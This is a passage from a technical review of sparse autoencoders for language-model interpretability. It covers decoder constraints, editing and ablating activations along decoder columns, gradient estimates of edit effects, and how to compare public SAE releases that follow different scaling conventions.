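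An orthogonality penalty has the same weakness as tied weights because it discourages all overlap between columns, even when the features themselves overlap. Suppose again that $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the two-column dictionary are separate features, and that $d_2$ occurs alone with strength 1 on 10% of inputs. Their cosine of 0.6 adds $0.25 \times 0.36 = 0.09$ to the loss. Replacing the second column with $(0,\ 1)$ removes this term. The input $d_2$ then needs both latents, with a total activation of 1.4 instead of 1, but on average that adds only $0.32 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 \approx 0.013$ to the loss, so training would lead to the wrong column.

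The penalty tends to harm rare features most, because its size for a pair of columns does not depend on how often their latents are active, while the benefit of the correct column does. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes a penalty on the activations instead. This penalty uses the cosine between two columns only as a weight and scales with the strength of the activations, which is meant to protect rare features. The two methods also work together.

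Other versions of the idea differ in what they count as overlap:

- *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared dot products between all pairs of columns, with the aim of making edits to one feature affect others less. This penalty cannot reach zero in an overcomplete dictionary.
- *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) pushes each encoder row to be perpendicular to the other latents' decoder columns. This allows the correct columns $d_1$ and $d_2$ with the tilted rows that cancel their crosstalk. But it also allows the absorbed pair in the city example, whose rows satisfy the same condition.
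- *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a second autoencoder on the columns alongside the first, and penalises columns that it can rebuild from a few simpler directions. A pair of merely similar columns need not incur this penalty, but a blend of several concepts should.

### Columns built from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, anchor the columns to the data. They group the activation vectors into 32,000 clusters, take the centre $c_j$ of each cluster, and build every column as a weighted average of these centres plus a small correction:

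$$d_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,c_j + r_i, \qquad a_{ij}\ge 0, \quad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1, \quad \lVert r_i\rVert \le \delta .$$

The centres stay fixed, and training changes only the weights $a_{ij}$ and the corrections $r_i$. After each update, the code sets negative weights to zero, divides each column's weights by their sum and shortens any correction longer than $\delta$. The short pseudocode in the main text computes the normalised weights with gradients switched off, so copying it literally would leave the weights untrained. The longer version in the appendix avoids this.

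A weighted average cannot be longer than the longest centre, so the constraint also limits how long columns can grow. Columns can still differ in length, so the earlier warning about folding under TopK applies.

On DINOv2, a vision model, the researchers compared this dictionary with an ordinary TopK one, each with 2,000 columns:

| | TopK | Archetypal, with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.52% | 89.34% |
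| Average cosine between matched columns of two runs | 0.542 | 0.927 |
| Largest cosine between two columns of one dictionary | 0.728 | 0.973 |

The constraint therefore worsens reconstruction by only 0.18 percentage points. It also has the opposite effect to an orthogonality penalty, since it leaves some columns almost parallel.

The city example shows how the constraint and the orthogonality penalty can conflict. Its only nonzero inputs are $(1,\ 0)$ and $(1,\ 1)$. No weighted average of the inputs points along $(0,\ 1)$, so if only small corrections are allowed, the constraint would force absorption, while the orthogonality penalty discourages it.

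Subtracting the mean $(0.4,\ 0.1)$ first changes this. Averaging the shifted inputs $(-0.4,\ -0.1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.9)$ with weights 0.6 and 0.4 gives $(0,\ 0.3)$, which points along $(0,\ 1)$. In general, if the data have zero mean, weighted averages can point in any direction the data span, although columns in unusual directions must be short. Fel and colleagues standardised their data, which normally includes subtracting the mean. In that case, the constraint alone rules out very few dictionaries, so something else may explain much of the stability.

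Decoders may be similar between runs partly because of their starting point. The published code starts each column at one of the centres, with no random component, so runs that reuse the centres begin with identical decoders. Training an ordinary TopK autoencoder from the same centres, without the constraint, would show how much the constraint adds. The archetypal columns also occupy a smaller region, which makes them easier to match between runs. A single direction accounts for about 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK.

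Other tests suggest that the columns are better as well as more repeatable. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each and measured how accurately the best single latent detected each object. On DINOv2, the average accuracy rose from 81% to 94%. All of these experiments used vision models, so the method's value for language models is still an open question.

### Removing the decoder

*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* replaces constraints on the decoder with constraints on the code. It argues that reconstruction matters mainly because it prevents dead latents, which leave part of the input unexplained, and duplicate latents, which add to the L1 penalty without improving the reconstruction. If the loss penalises both directly, the decoder becomes unnecessary.

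The model is a single linear layer with a ReLU, trained on

$$-\log\sum_j e^{-f_j} \;-\; \lambda_v\sum_j \log \text{Var}(f_j) \;+\; \lambda_c\,\lVert \text{Corr}(f) - I\rVert_F^2 .$$

Unlike in an ordinary autoencoder, a low output means that the input matches the latent well. The first term rewards at least one good match, but it is lowest when every output is zero, so on its own it leads to collapse. The second term requires each output to vary across inputs, and the third penalises correlations between outputs.

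An experiment with 64 latents on MNIST was consistent with this account. With the first term alone, all 64 latents died. Adding the variance term kept them all alive, but they were nearly identical. Adding the correlation term reduced the redundancy from 1,875 to 29. A linear classifier then identified digits from the code with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for an ordinary autoencoder of the same width. Removing the decoder also halved the number of parameters.

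The comparison is a weak test of whether the method can replace sparse autoencoders. Both models had far fewer latents than the 784 pixels, so neither had to represent more features than dimensions. The ordinary autoencoder used half its latents on each image and did worse than a classifier on the raw pixels, which scores about 92%.

When the transposed encoder is used as a makeshift decoder, reconstruction is much worse than with the ordinary autoencoder (a mean squared error of 0.143 compared with 0.026), although the model was never trained for reconstruction.

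Editing is harder too, because this model has no decoder columns to add to an activation. The transposed encoder row could be a substitute, but it was trained only to detect a pattern. The learned patterns are also whole digits that compete to match an image, rather than parts that add up to it. Even the direction of an edit is unclear, because an output of zero counts as a match. An average image matches about 47 of the 64 latents, and strengthening a pattern would mean lowering an output that is often already zero.

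## Editing a model's activations with decoder columns

To edit a language model with a decoder column, a program stops the model at the autoencoder's layer, moves the activation vector $x$ along the column, and lets the remaining layers run on the result. Three edits are common:

| Edit | Edited activation | New value of the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Add $\alpha$ | $x + \alpha\,d_i$ | $f_i + \alpha$ |
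| Clamp to $c$ | $x + (c - f_i)\,d_i$ | $c$ |
| Remove | $x - f_i\,d_i$ | 0 |

Steering usually means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder column to the activation. Ablating, or removing, a latent means clamping it to zero. In the two-column dictionary, where $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, the activation $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ has the code $(2,\ 1)$. Adding $3d_1$ gives $(5.6,\ 0.8)$, and so does clamping the first latent to 5. Removing the first latent leaves $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, which is $d_2$.

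Adding a fixed multiple of a decoder column shifts the model's activations by the same vector on every input, while the shift from clamping a latent depends on the latent's current activation. For example, clamping the first latent to 5 adds $3\,d_1$ where its activation is 2 and subtracts $3\,d_1$ where its activation is 8. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steers by addition because an average over many texts would mix amplification with suppression if the latent were clamped.

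Steering with a negative strength can make a feature's coefficient negative, while removal sets it to zero. Subtracting $5\,d_1$ from $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ leaves the first feature with a coefficient of $-3$, which may never occur in the model's own activations. A ReLU encoder returns zero for the first latent in both cases, so the two edits can't be told apart from the code, but the later layers receive very different vectors.

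### Keeping the reconstruction error

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error, so that

$$x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + e .$$

An error-preserving edit changes the code from $f$ to $f'$ and keeps everything else:

$$x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,f' + b_{\text{dec}} + e = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f).$$

The second step substitutes $e = x - W_{\text{dec}}f - b_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder bias cancels. The bias can still affect the edit through $f$ if the encoder subtracts it from the input. All three edits in the table above preserve the error $e$.

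The alternative is to feed the decoder's output for the new code back into the model:

$$x'_{\text{replace}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f' + b_{\text{dec}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f) - e .$$

Replacing the activation with the decoder's output for the edited latents $f'$ also deletes the reconstruction error, so any change in the model's behaviour combines the effect of the edit with the damage from imperfect reconstruction. That damage includes any error in the decoder bias. If the bias is $(9.5,\ 0)$ when it should be $(10,\ 0)$, and the latents do not make up the difference, replacement shifts every activation by $-0.5$ in the first coordinate. A null edit, with $f' = f$, is a simple check because the error-preserving version returns exactly $x$, while replacement returns $\hat{x}$.

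If the error contains part of the feature, keeping the error leaves that part in the activation. For example, if the same activation has the shrunken code $(1.9,\ 0.9)$, removing the second latent should ideally give $(2,\ 0)$. The error-preserving edit gives $(2.06,\ 0.08)$, which still contains a tenth of $d_2$. Replacement gives $(1.9,\ 0)$, which removes the second feature completely but also weakens the first. Both results are a distance of $0.1$ from the ideal one.

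Lamsiyah and colleagues add that an edited activation can fall outside the range the model normally produces even if the edit preserves the error. They suggest controls such as using naturally occurring replacement values and making edits of equal size in other directions.

### Strength and column length

Adding column $d_i$ with strength $\alpha$ moves the activation by $|\alpha|\,\lVert d_i\rVert$. If the column has length 0.25, a strength of 8 moves the activation by 2. Folding makes the column's length 1, so the same strength moves the activation by 8, and reproducing the old edit requires a strength of 2. A clamp target needs the same conversion. Removing the latent requires no conversion, because folding leaves $f_i d_i$ unchanged. Neither does a target expressed as a multiple of the latent's largest observed activation, because folding rescales that maximum too.

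Unit-norm columns do not make strengths comparable between language models, because some models have much longer activation vectors than others. A more portable measure is the edit's length as a share of a typical activation's length:

$$r = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert d_i\rVert}{\text{typical }\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, chose their range of strengths in this spirit. They steered three instruction-tuned models with columns scaled to length 1:

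| Model | Average activation length | Largest strength in the main sweep | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 400 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 10 | 29% |

A strength of 10 is therefore a substantial edit in the Llama model but only 0.6% of an average activation in Qwen.

The choice of average also matters. An edit perpendicular to the activation, with a length that is a share $r$ of the activation's, multiplies the activation's length by $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$ and leaves a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$ between the old and new vectors. For a share of 63%, the length should grow by a factor of 1.18, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured 1.57 for one Qwen latent at a strength of $-1{,}000$, with a cosine of 0.64, which corresponds to a share of about 120%. They attribute the gap to the generated tokens, whose activations have an average length of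 only about 840. A few very long vectors, such as massive activations, can also inflate an average, so it is better to use the median length over the tokens that the edit will change.

The strength of an edit also depends on how many tokens are edited. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add the column at every token, including those in the prompt, while Duan adds it only at the last token. The same value of $\alpha$ could therefore have quite different effects in the two procedures.

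### Editing several latents at once

When an edit changes several latents, its size is the length of the summed vector:

$$\left\lVert\sum_i \alpha_i d_i\right\rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

In the two-column dictionary, $d_1 + d_2 = (1.6,\ 0.8)$ has length 1.79, not 2. Raising one latent by 1 and lowering the other by 1 moves the activation by only 0.89, because the columns partly cancel. For $k$ perpendicular unit-norm columns, the sum has length $\sqrt{k}$.

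Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen jointly edited three Qwen latents, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The pairwise cosines of their decoder columns are $-0.02$, 0.24 and 0.11, so the sum of the columns has length 1.91. Subtracting 500 times each column therefore moves the activation by 955, so the joint edit should be compared with a single column at $-1{,}000$ rather than $-500$.

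Edits of equal length damaged the output in different ways. The joint edit sometimes produced recipes and repair instructions that had the usual layout but meaningless codes instead of content. A strict test for such codes flagged 7 of its 72 completions, compared with 1 of 90 for a single column at $-1{,}000$ and 6 of 2,400 for 50 random directions at that strength. The researchers also tried five other triples of latents with almost the same summed length and found no such codes in 360 completions. But between 8% and 54% of these triples' outputs were degenerate by a standard check for loops and very short text, compared with 4% for the original triple.

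Editing three latents together at a strength of 200 made 58% of Gemma's outputs on unrelated prompts degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same total length. A fair comparison requires matching the length, and even then the direction has a large effect.

### Reading an edited activation back

Researchers often encode an edited activation again to check that the edit worked. If the edit changes the code by $\Delta f$, the encoder's pre-activations change by

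$$W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta f .$$

In the two-column dictionary, adding $d_1$ to an activation raises the tied encoder's two readings by 1 and 0.6, and the 0.6 is crosstalk. The same edit raises the readings of the untied encoder with rows $(1,\ -0.75)$ and $(0,\ 1.25)$ by 1 and 0.

A clamped latent does not always read back its target. Let $p_i$ be its pre-activation before the edit and $g_i = w_i\cdot d_i$ its response to its own column. After a clamp to $c$, its pre-activation is

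$$p_i + g_i\,(c - f_i).$$

This equals $c$ if the latent was already active, so that $p_i = f_i$, and if $g_i = 1$. Otherwise the reading can be wrong in several ways:

- **An inactive latent may start below zero.** On the input $(0,\ 1)$, the untied encoder gives the first latent a pre-activation of $-0.75$, which ReLU turns into 0. Clamping it to 2 produces $(2,\ 1)$, and the latent reads 1.25.
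- **The encoder row may respond too weakly or too strongly to its column.** With $g_i = 0.8$, a clamp from 2 to 5 reads back 4.4, and a removed latent still reads 0.4.
- **The activation function may discard the value.** JumpReLU returns zero for a target below the latent's threshold. Under TopK, the clamped latent may miss the top $k$, or it may displace a latent that the edit did not touch.
- **Several clamps may interfere.** Starting from zero, clamping both latents of the tied autoencoder to 1 adds $d_1 + d_2$, and both then read 1.6.

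In the last case, adding 0.625 of each column would make both readings 1. But if the columns are the true features, the activation would then contain too little of each, so a wrong reading does not prove that the edit was wrong.

Crosstalk does more harm when the edit depends on the encoder, as clamping and removal do. The tied encoder without biases gives the activation $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ latent values of $(2.6,\ 2.2)$. Removing the first latent subtracts $2.6\,d_1$ and leaves $(0,\ 0.8)$ instead of the correct $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. Removing both latents overshoots zero and leaves $(-1.32,\ -0.96)$. Steering by adding $\alpha\,d_i$ uses only the decoder, so an inaccurate encoder affects it only by influencing which latent someone chooses.

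### Setting a latent to zero or to its mean

Zero ablation assumes that an activation of zero represents the absence of the feature, and that the decoder bias already supplies everything the inputs have in common. Mean ablation replaces the latent's activation with its average $r_i$:

$$x' = x + (r_i - f_i)\,d_i .$$

Mean ablation, which fixes latent $i$ at its mean activation $r_i$, is equivalent to deleting the latent and adding $r_i d_i$ to the decoder bias, where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder column. If the other latents' activations stay the same, this bias also gives the lowest squared error without the latent. Mean ablation leaves the average activation vector unchanged, whereas zero ablation shifts it by $-r_i d_i$.

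The choice between zero and mean ablation matters most for latents that act as a missing decoder bias, such as the earlier one with a constant activation of 10. Zero ablation removes that latent's constant offset from the model's activations on every input, which may disrupt the model badly and make the latent look essential. Mean ablation changes nothing, because the latent's activation always equals its mean.

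Neither zero ablation nor mean ablation works well if a latent carries a feature on top of a constant baseline. For example, if the latent's activation is 12 on the 30% of inputs where the feature is present and 10 on the rest, its mean is 10.6. When the feature is present, zero ablation changes the activation by $-12$ and mean ablation changes it by $-1.4$. Setting the activation to 10, a change of $-2$, would remove only the feature, but this requires knowing the baseline, perhaps from a histogram of the latent's activations.

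For an ordinary sparse latent, zero ablation and mean ablation differ little. If a latent has an activation of 2 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.02. Mean ablation reduces it by 1.98 instead of 2 where it is active and adds 0.02 everywhere else. These additions accumulate when someone ablates thousands of latents together. Setting every latent to zero leaves $b_{\text{dec}} + e$, while setting every latent to its mean leaves the average reconstruction plus $e$.

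### Estimating an ablation from gradients

Running a separate ablation for every latent in a large dictionary takes a lot of computation. A gradient gives a cheaper estimate. If $F$ is an output of the language model, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, then for a small edit $\Delta$

$$F(x + \Delta) - F(x) \approx \Delta\cdot\nabla F(x).$$

The estimated change in $F$ is $\alpha\,d_i\cdot\nabla F$ for steering and $-f_i\,d_i\cdot\nabla F$ for removal, each summed over the edited tokens. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient needed to compute these estimates for every latent at that layer.

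*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares this estimate with predictions from correlations. Researchers often look for the latents behind a behaviour by checking which activations vary with it, and a linear probe can turn such a correlation into a predicted effect. That prediction can be wrong. For example, if two coordinates of the activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, but editing the first alone does not change the output.

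The study used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one public autoencoder, on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. The researchers used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to test them. With small steering steps, the median ratio of the actual effect to the gradient estimate was between 1.000 and 1.001 in each model. For the typical latent, the probe coefficient was more than a hundred times too large. When the researchers removed single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases where the removal had any effect, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

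A random guess would get about half the directions right, so the probe's result needs explaining. The researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe read only the last token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable estimated effect but a probe prediction near zero, mostly because they were never active at that token. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects.

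One prompt shows how much the two rankings can differ. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a correlational method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although it changed the activations by only a quarter as much. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results.

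The average effect also depends on whether the latent is active on the inputs where the model is sensitive to it. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on 10% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output has a slope along the latent's decoder column of 1 on those same prompts and 0 on the rest. Removing the latent lowers the output by 0.2 on average. The average activation times the average slope is only 0.02, so the estimate has to multiply activation by slope on each prompt before averaging.

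Gradient estimates of an edit's effect become unreliable when the edit is large. When Guo and colleagues steered a latent by its largest observed activation, the gradient gave the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size in most cases. It is therefore best to use gradients to shortlist edits and then run those edits at the intended strength.

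Correctly predicting an edit's effect does not show that the unedited model computes its output the same way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), which has a simple version in two dimensions. Suppose the first coordinate carries a concept that no later layer uses, and the second affects the output but is normally zero. Copying the component along $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ from $(1,\ 0)$ into $(0,\ 0)$ gives $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. The output changes because of the second coordinate, which was zero in both original activations. Conversely, removing a latent that the model uses may have no effect, because the model can compute the same answer another way.

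### Matching edits by length or by effect

Two encoders can assign different codes to the same activation even if they share a decoder. The edits made from those codes then differ in direction and length, so anyone comparing them has to choose what to hold equal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several options in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, using pairs of sentences with contrasting grammar, such as a singular and a plural subject.

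They took a fixed group $G$ of latents that affects the choice between "is" and "are", and transferred its activations from one sentence to the other:

$$x' = x + \sum_{i\in G}\left(f_i^{\text{donor}} - f_i\right)d_i .$$

This edit preserves the reconstruction error. The researchers built one version from the encoder's code and another from a refit, which kept the same active latents but chose their non-negative activations to minimise the squared error. They then scaled the second version by one factor per input to match either the first version's total length or its effect on the model's predictions. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure that effect as a shift in the distribution over next tokens.

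On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, with a group of 12 latents, the two edits' effects on the answer differed by an average of 0.181 logits when matched by length and 0.021 when matched by KL divergence. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before it becomes a probability. The encoder's edit made the donor sentence's answer win on 175 inputs. The length-matched refit did so on 164 of these and on one other input, while the KL-matched refit did so on the same 175 inputs as the encoder's edit.

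The matching procedure could account for part of this improvement, because the KL divergence includes the two answers under test. Leaving those answers out raised the average difference slightly, to 0.029, and lost two of the 175 cases.

In a harsher test on Gemma-2-9B, edits of equal length had different effects. The researchers constructed codes that reconstructed the activations as well as the encoder's codes did. At every token, the edits from the two sets of codes had equal length but pointed as little as possible in the same direction. Their effects differed by 0.752 logits on average. Matching the edits by KL divergence reduced this difference to 0.028 on the 478 of 504 inputs for which the search found a suitable factor.

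Matching the two edits by length at each token did better than KL matching in one small comparison. On 24 inputs about the choice between "himself" and "herself", the edits were nearly parallel but distributed their length differently over the tokens. Matching length at each token left a difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL matching and 0.085 for matching total length.

KL matching is useful for diagnosis, but it cannot be used to set the strength in advance because it requires the model's outputs on the input being tested. A single factor chosen from other inputs was much less effective. For the constructed codes on Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average difference from 0.876 to 0.704 but made results worse on 216 of 346 inputs. Zhang and colleagues also stress that matching the encoder's edit does not make an edit correct, since they use the encoder's code only as a reference point.

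### Predicting side effects from the weights

Some properties of the decoder may predict which latents will have side effects. Duan tested 300 latents in each of four public autoencoders by adding each latent's decoder column, with a coefficient of 1, at the last token. The first measure was consistency, or how similar the change in the model's output was across texts. The second was the number of latents in a later layer that changed noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the output.

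The predictors included the length of the column, the cosine between the encoder row and the column, and crowding, which is the average absolute cosine between a column and its nearest neighbours. Others came from activation statistics and from the column's direct effect on each output token. A regression on these predictors then picked out groups of new latents that should steer cleanly or messily, and Duan compared the groups on fresh text:

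| Model | Column lengths | Consistency (clean / messy) | Side effects per unit of effect (clean / messy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | equal | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | equal | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707* |
| Gemma-2-2B | equal | 0.174 / 0.214* | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | varied | 0.220 / 0.212* | 0.209 / 0.281 |

*Difference not statistically significant.

Only the GPT-2 latents improved on both measures, and their difference in side effects was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. The best single predictor also varied between models. In GPT-2 it was crowding, which had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the number of later latents that changed. This makes sense because a column with close neighbours is more likely to affect whatever reads those neighbours. The cosine between encoder row and decoder column was not the best predictor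 in any of the four models.

Column length could be informative only in the Llama autoencoder, since the other three had columns of equal length. In the Llama autoencoder, column length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the effect, largely because adding one times a longer column is a larger edit. Column length also correlated with consistency (0.37) and with the number of later latents that changed (0.41). But when Duan controlled for the size of the effect and the latent's usual activation, the correlation between consistency and its prediction from the weights fell from 0.37 to 0.15. Repeating the experiment with unit-norm columns would show more directly whether length is itself informative.

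These results apply to weak edits. In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, the average KL divergence after an edit was at most about 0.007. When Duan doubled the edit strength in GPT-2, the clean latents were still more consistent, but they no longer had significantly fewer side effects. With the main method, there was also no significant difference on either measure in a Llama autoencoder with four times as many latents. So this kind of screen needs to be tested on each dictionary, at the strength someone intends to use.

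### Decoder columns as steering vectors

Simpler steering vectors often work better than decoder columns. The usual baseline is a difference in means, the average activation on texts with some property minus the average on texts without it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), as finding that simple baselines outperform steering with sparse autoencoders. CLaS-Bench, by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that on this benchmark, a difference in means of the original activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while a version based on an autoencoder scored 42.3.

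The size of that gap is hard to attribute to the decoder. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the two methods had different layers available, and the selected settings used layer 20 for the original activations and layer 25 for the autoencoder. Both used a strength of 5, but equal strengths give edits of equal size only if the vectors have the same length.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that poor steering results often come from selecting latents by the text that activates them. They found that latents that respond well to a concept in the input rarely have a strong effect on the output. Guo and colleagues provide independent support from 28 comparisons among latents that a correlational method had selected. Ranking by gradient put the most effective latent first 16 times, compared with three times for the correlational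 score and once for the probe coefficient. The modest steering gains from weight decay may also have come from which latents survived training.

The text that activates a latent can be misleading about the effects of steering with it, even when those effects are strong. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments on Gemma, one latent was most active on disclaimers about being an AI. Steering with it at a strength of $-200$ reduced the share of answers with such a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as expected. But the share written in a collective "we" also rose from 6% to 100%, which the activating text gave no reason to expect. The answers remained about as varied as before, so this change was not simply a sign of a broken model.

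Fluency needs to be measured separately, because common checks miss some of the damage from steering. For one Qwen latent at a steering strength of 500, a detector for loops and very short text found no degenerate outputs, but only 12 of 96 completions were free of repeated phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A benchmark that relies on such a detector could therefore give a high score to a steering strength that damages the text.

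The choice of activations used to build a baseline can also give it an advantage. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models, keeping the form of the edit fixed and changing only where they collected the activations. They counted an answer as a success if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. The success rate was 0.198 when they averaged activations over answers that already showed the behaviour, and 0.476 when they took them from the last token of a prompt asking for the behaviour, before any answer. Both rates are averages over several ways of building the vector, including one based on autoencoder latents for two of the models.

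A fair test of decoder columns would select latents and compute the difference-in-means baseline from the same activations at the same layer. It would search the same range of edit lengths for both methods and compare them at equal KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The difference in means may well still work better when there are labelled examples of the behaviour, because it uses them directly. A decoder column is more useful when there are no labelled examples, because training the autoencoder produces it before anyone has chosen a behaviour to change.

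## Comparing autoencoders that use different decoder conventions

Two autoencoders can do the same job and still have very different errors, L1 values and steering strengths, because these numbers depend on how their developers scaled the inputs and the decoder columns. Judging which decoder is better requires putting both autoencoders in the same units first.

Several groups have released large collections of autoencoders, each with its own conventions. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) provides more than 400 for Google's Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) does the same for Gemma 3. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) provides 256 for Llama-3.1-8B, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models. The table compares these collections with the main training recipes.

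| Recipe or release | Decoder columns | Encoder at the start | Biases | Input scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2023 (historical) | length 1 | random | decoder bias, also subtracted from the input | none described |
| Anthropic, April 2024 (historical) | free, starting near 0.1 | transpose of decoder | no subtraction; both start at zero | average length $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | free, starting near 0.58 | transpose times $n/m$ | no subtraction; encoder bias set from data | average length $\sqrt{n}$ |
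| OpenAI's TopK models, 2024 | length 1 | parallel to the columns | one vector, subtracted and added back | every vector centred and scaled to length 1 |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | length 1 | transpose | subtraction in training only; both start at zero | mean squared length 1 in training only |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | length 1 | transpose | as in Gemma Scope | as in Gemma Scope |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | lengths may differ | check the configuration | check the configuration | check the configuration |
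| SAEBench defaults, 2025 | length 1 | transpose | decoder bias starts at the geometric median | mean squared length 1 in training only |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | no stated rule | no stated rule | encoder and decoder bias | no stated rule; very long activations left out |

No recipe with a documented encoder keeps it tied to the decoder throughout training. Anthropic has replaced both of the historical entries, so they are useful mainly for reading older results. The 2024 collections are still useful for the language models they cover.

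In the SAEBench row, the initialisation and input scaling come from Karvonen and colleagues, the column length from Jedryszek and Crook, and the starting value of the bias from *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026).

### Checking the files

A release's own paper and configuration files are a safer source than someone else's summary. For example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five collections by language model, training data, layer, width and activation function, but not by column length, bias or input scaling. Its table also omits the largest dictionaries in three of the collections, including the million-latent ones in both Gemma Scope releases.

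The same paper shows why column length should be reported. With its autoencoders, steering Qwen3 models towards refusal works best at strengths of 0.3 to 0.5, and refusals collapse at larger strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B. With unit-norm columns, a strength of 0.5 would change such an activation by about 0.03% of its length, far too little to have these effects. Either the columns in the refusal paper are much longer than 1 or its steering code rescales them. The paper states no rule for column length, so anyone reusing its strengths should measure the columns first.

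Column lengths can always be computed from the weights. This is worth doing for Llama Scope before any conversion, because its developers' training library, OpenMOSS, has an option to rank latents by $f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$, which is useful only if the lengths differ.

It can be harder to tell how an autoencoder treats its biases. According to BestHub's *Alibaba’s Qwen‑Scope*, each Qwen-Scope checkpoint for Qwen3.5-27B contains two matrices and two bias vectors. An encoder needs these four arrays whether or not it subtracts the decoder bias, so their presence doesn't show which convention was used. If the bias is large, running the autoencoder both ways on real activations should show which is right, because the wrong version will reconstruct noticeably worse. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a separate release for a newer Qwen model, avoids the ambiguity by storing a pre-encoder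 bias and the input scale in each checkpoint.

A released autoencoder's latent activations can also differ in scale from those in its training logs. Lieberum and colleagues divide the language model's activations by a constant $C$ during training and undo this before release without changing the decoder columns, so every latent's activation grows by a factor of $C$. If $C$ is 200, an activation of 0.05 during training becomes 10 after release. The paper uses the same symbol for both values, so the change of scale is easy to miss.

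### The procedure

A fair comparison takes the following steps:

1. Record each autoencoder's column lengths, activation function, biases, input scaling and excluded tokens.
2. Convert both to unit-norm columns and unscaled inputs, and check that their outputs have not changed. If a TopK autoencoder has unequal columns, leave its weights alone and report $f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$ as the strength of each latent.
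3. Run both on the same held-out text, at the same layer and position in the language model.
4. Plot reconstruction error and the increase in the language model's loss against L0, using several autoencoders of each type.
5. Count the live latents in each dictionary on the same text.
6. Repeat the training with several seeds, if possible.
7. Compare edits that move the original activation by the same distance.

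OpenAI's models are an exception to step 2, because they scale each input separately. Their outputs can still be restored to the original scale before measuring the error.

### A ranking that reverses

Take the input $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ from the two-column dictionary and two hypothetical ReLU autoencoders, A and B.

Autoencoder A has the decoder columns $(5,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 5)$ and was trained on inputs multiplied by 0.5. It receives $(1.3,\ 0.4)$, produces the code $(0.25,\ 0.06)$ and returns $(1.25,\ 0.3)$. Its squared error is $0.05^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.0125$.

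Autoencoder B has the unit-norm columns $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and takes unscaled inputs. Its code is the shrunken $(1.9,\ 0.9)$ from the first section, which gives a squared error of 0.032.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of activations, as logged | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| Squared error, as logged | 0.0125 | 0.032 |
| Sum of activations, after conversion | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Squared error, after conversion | 0.05 | 0.032 |

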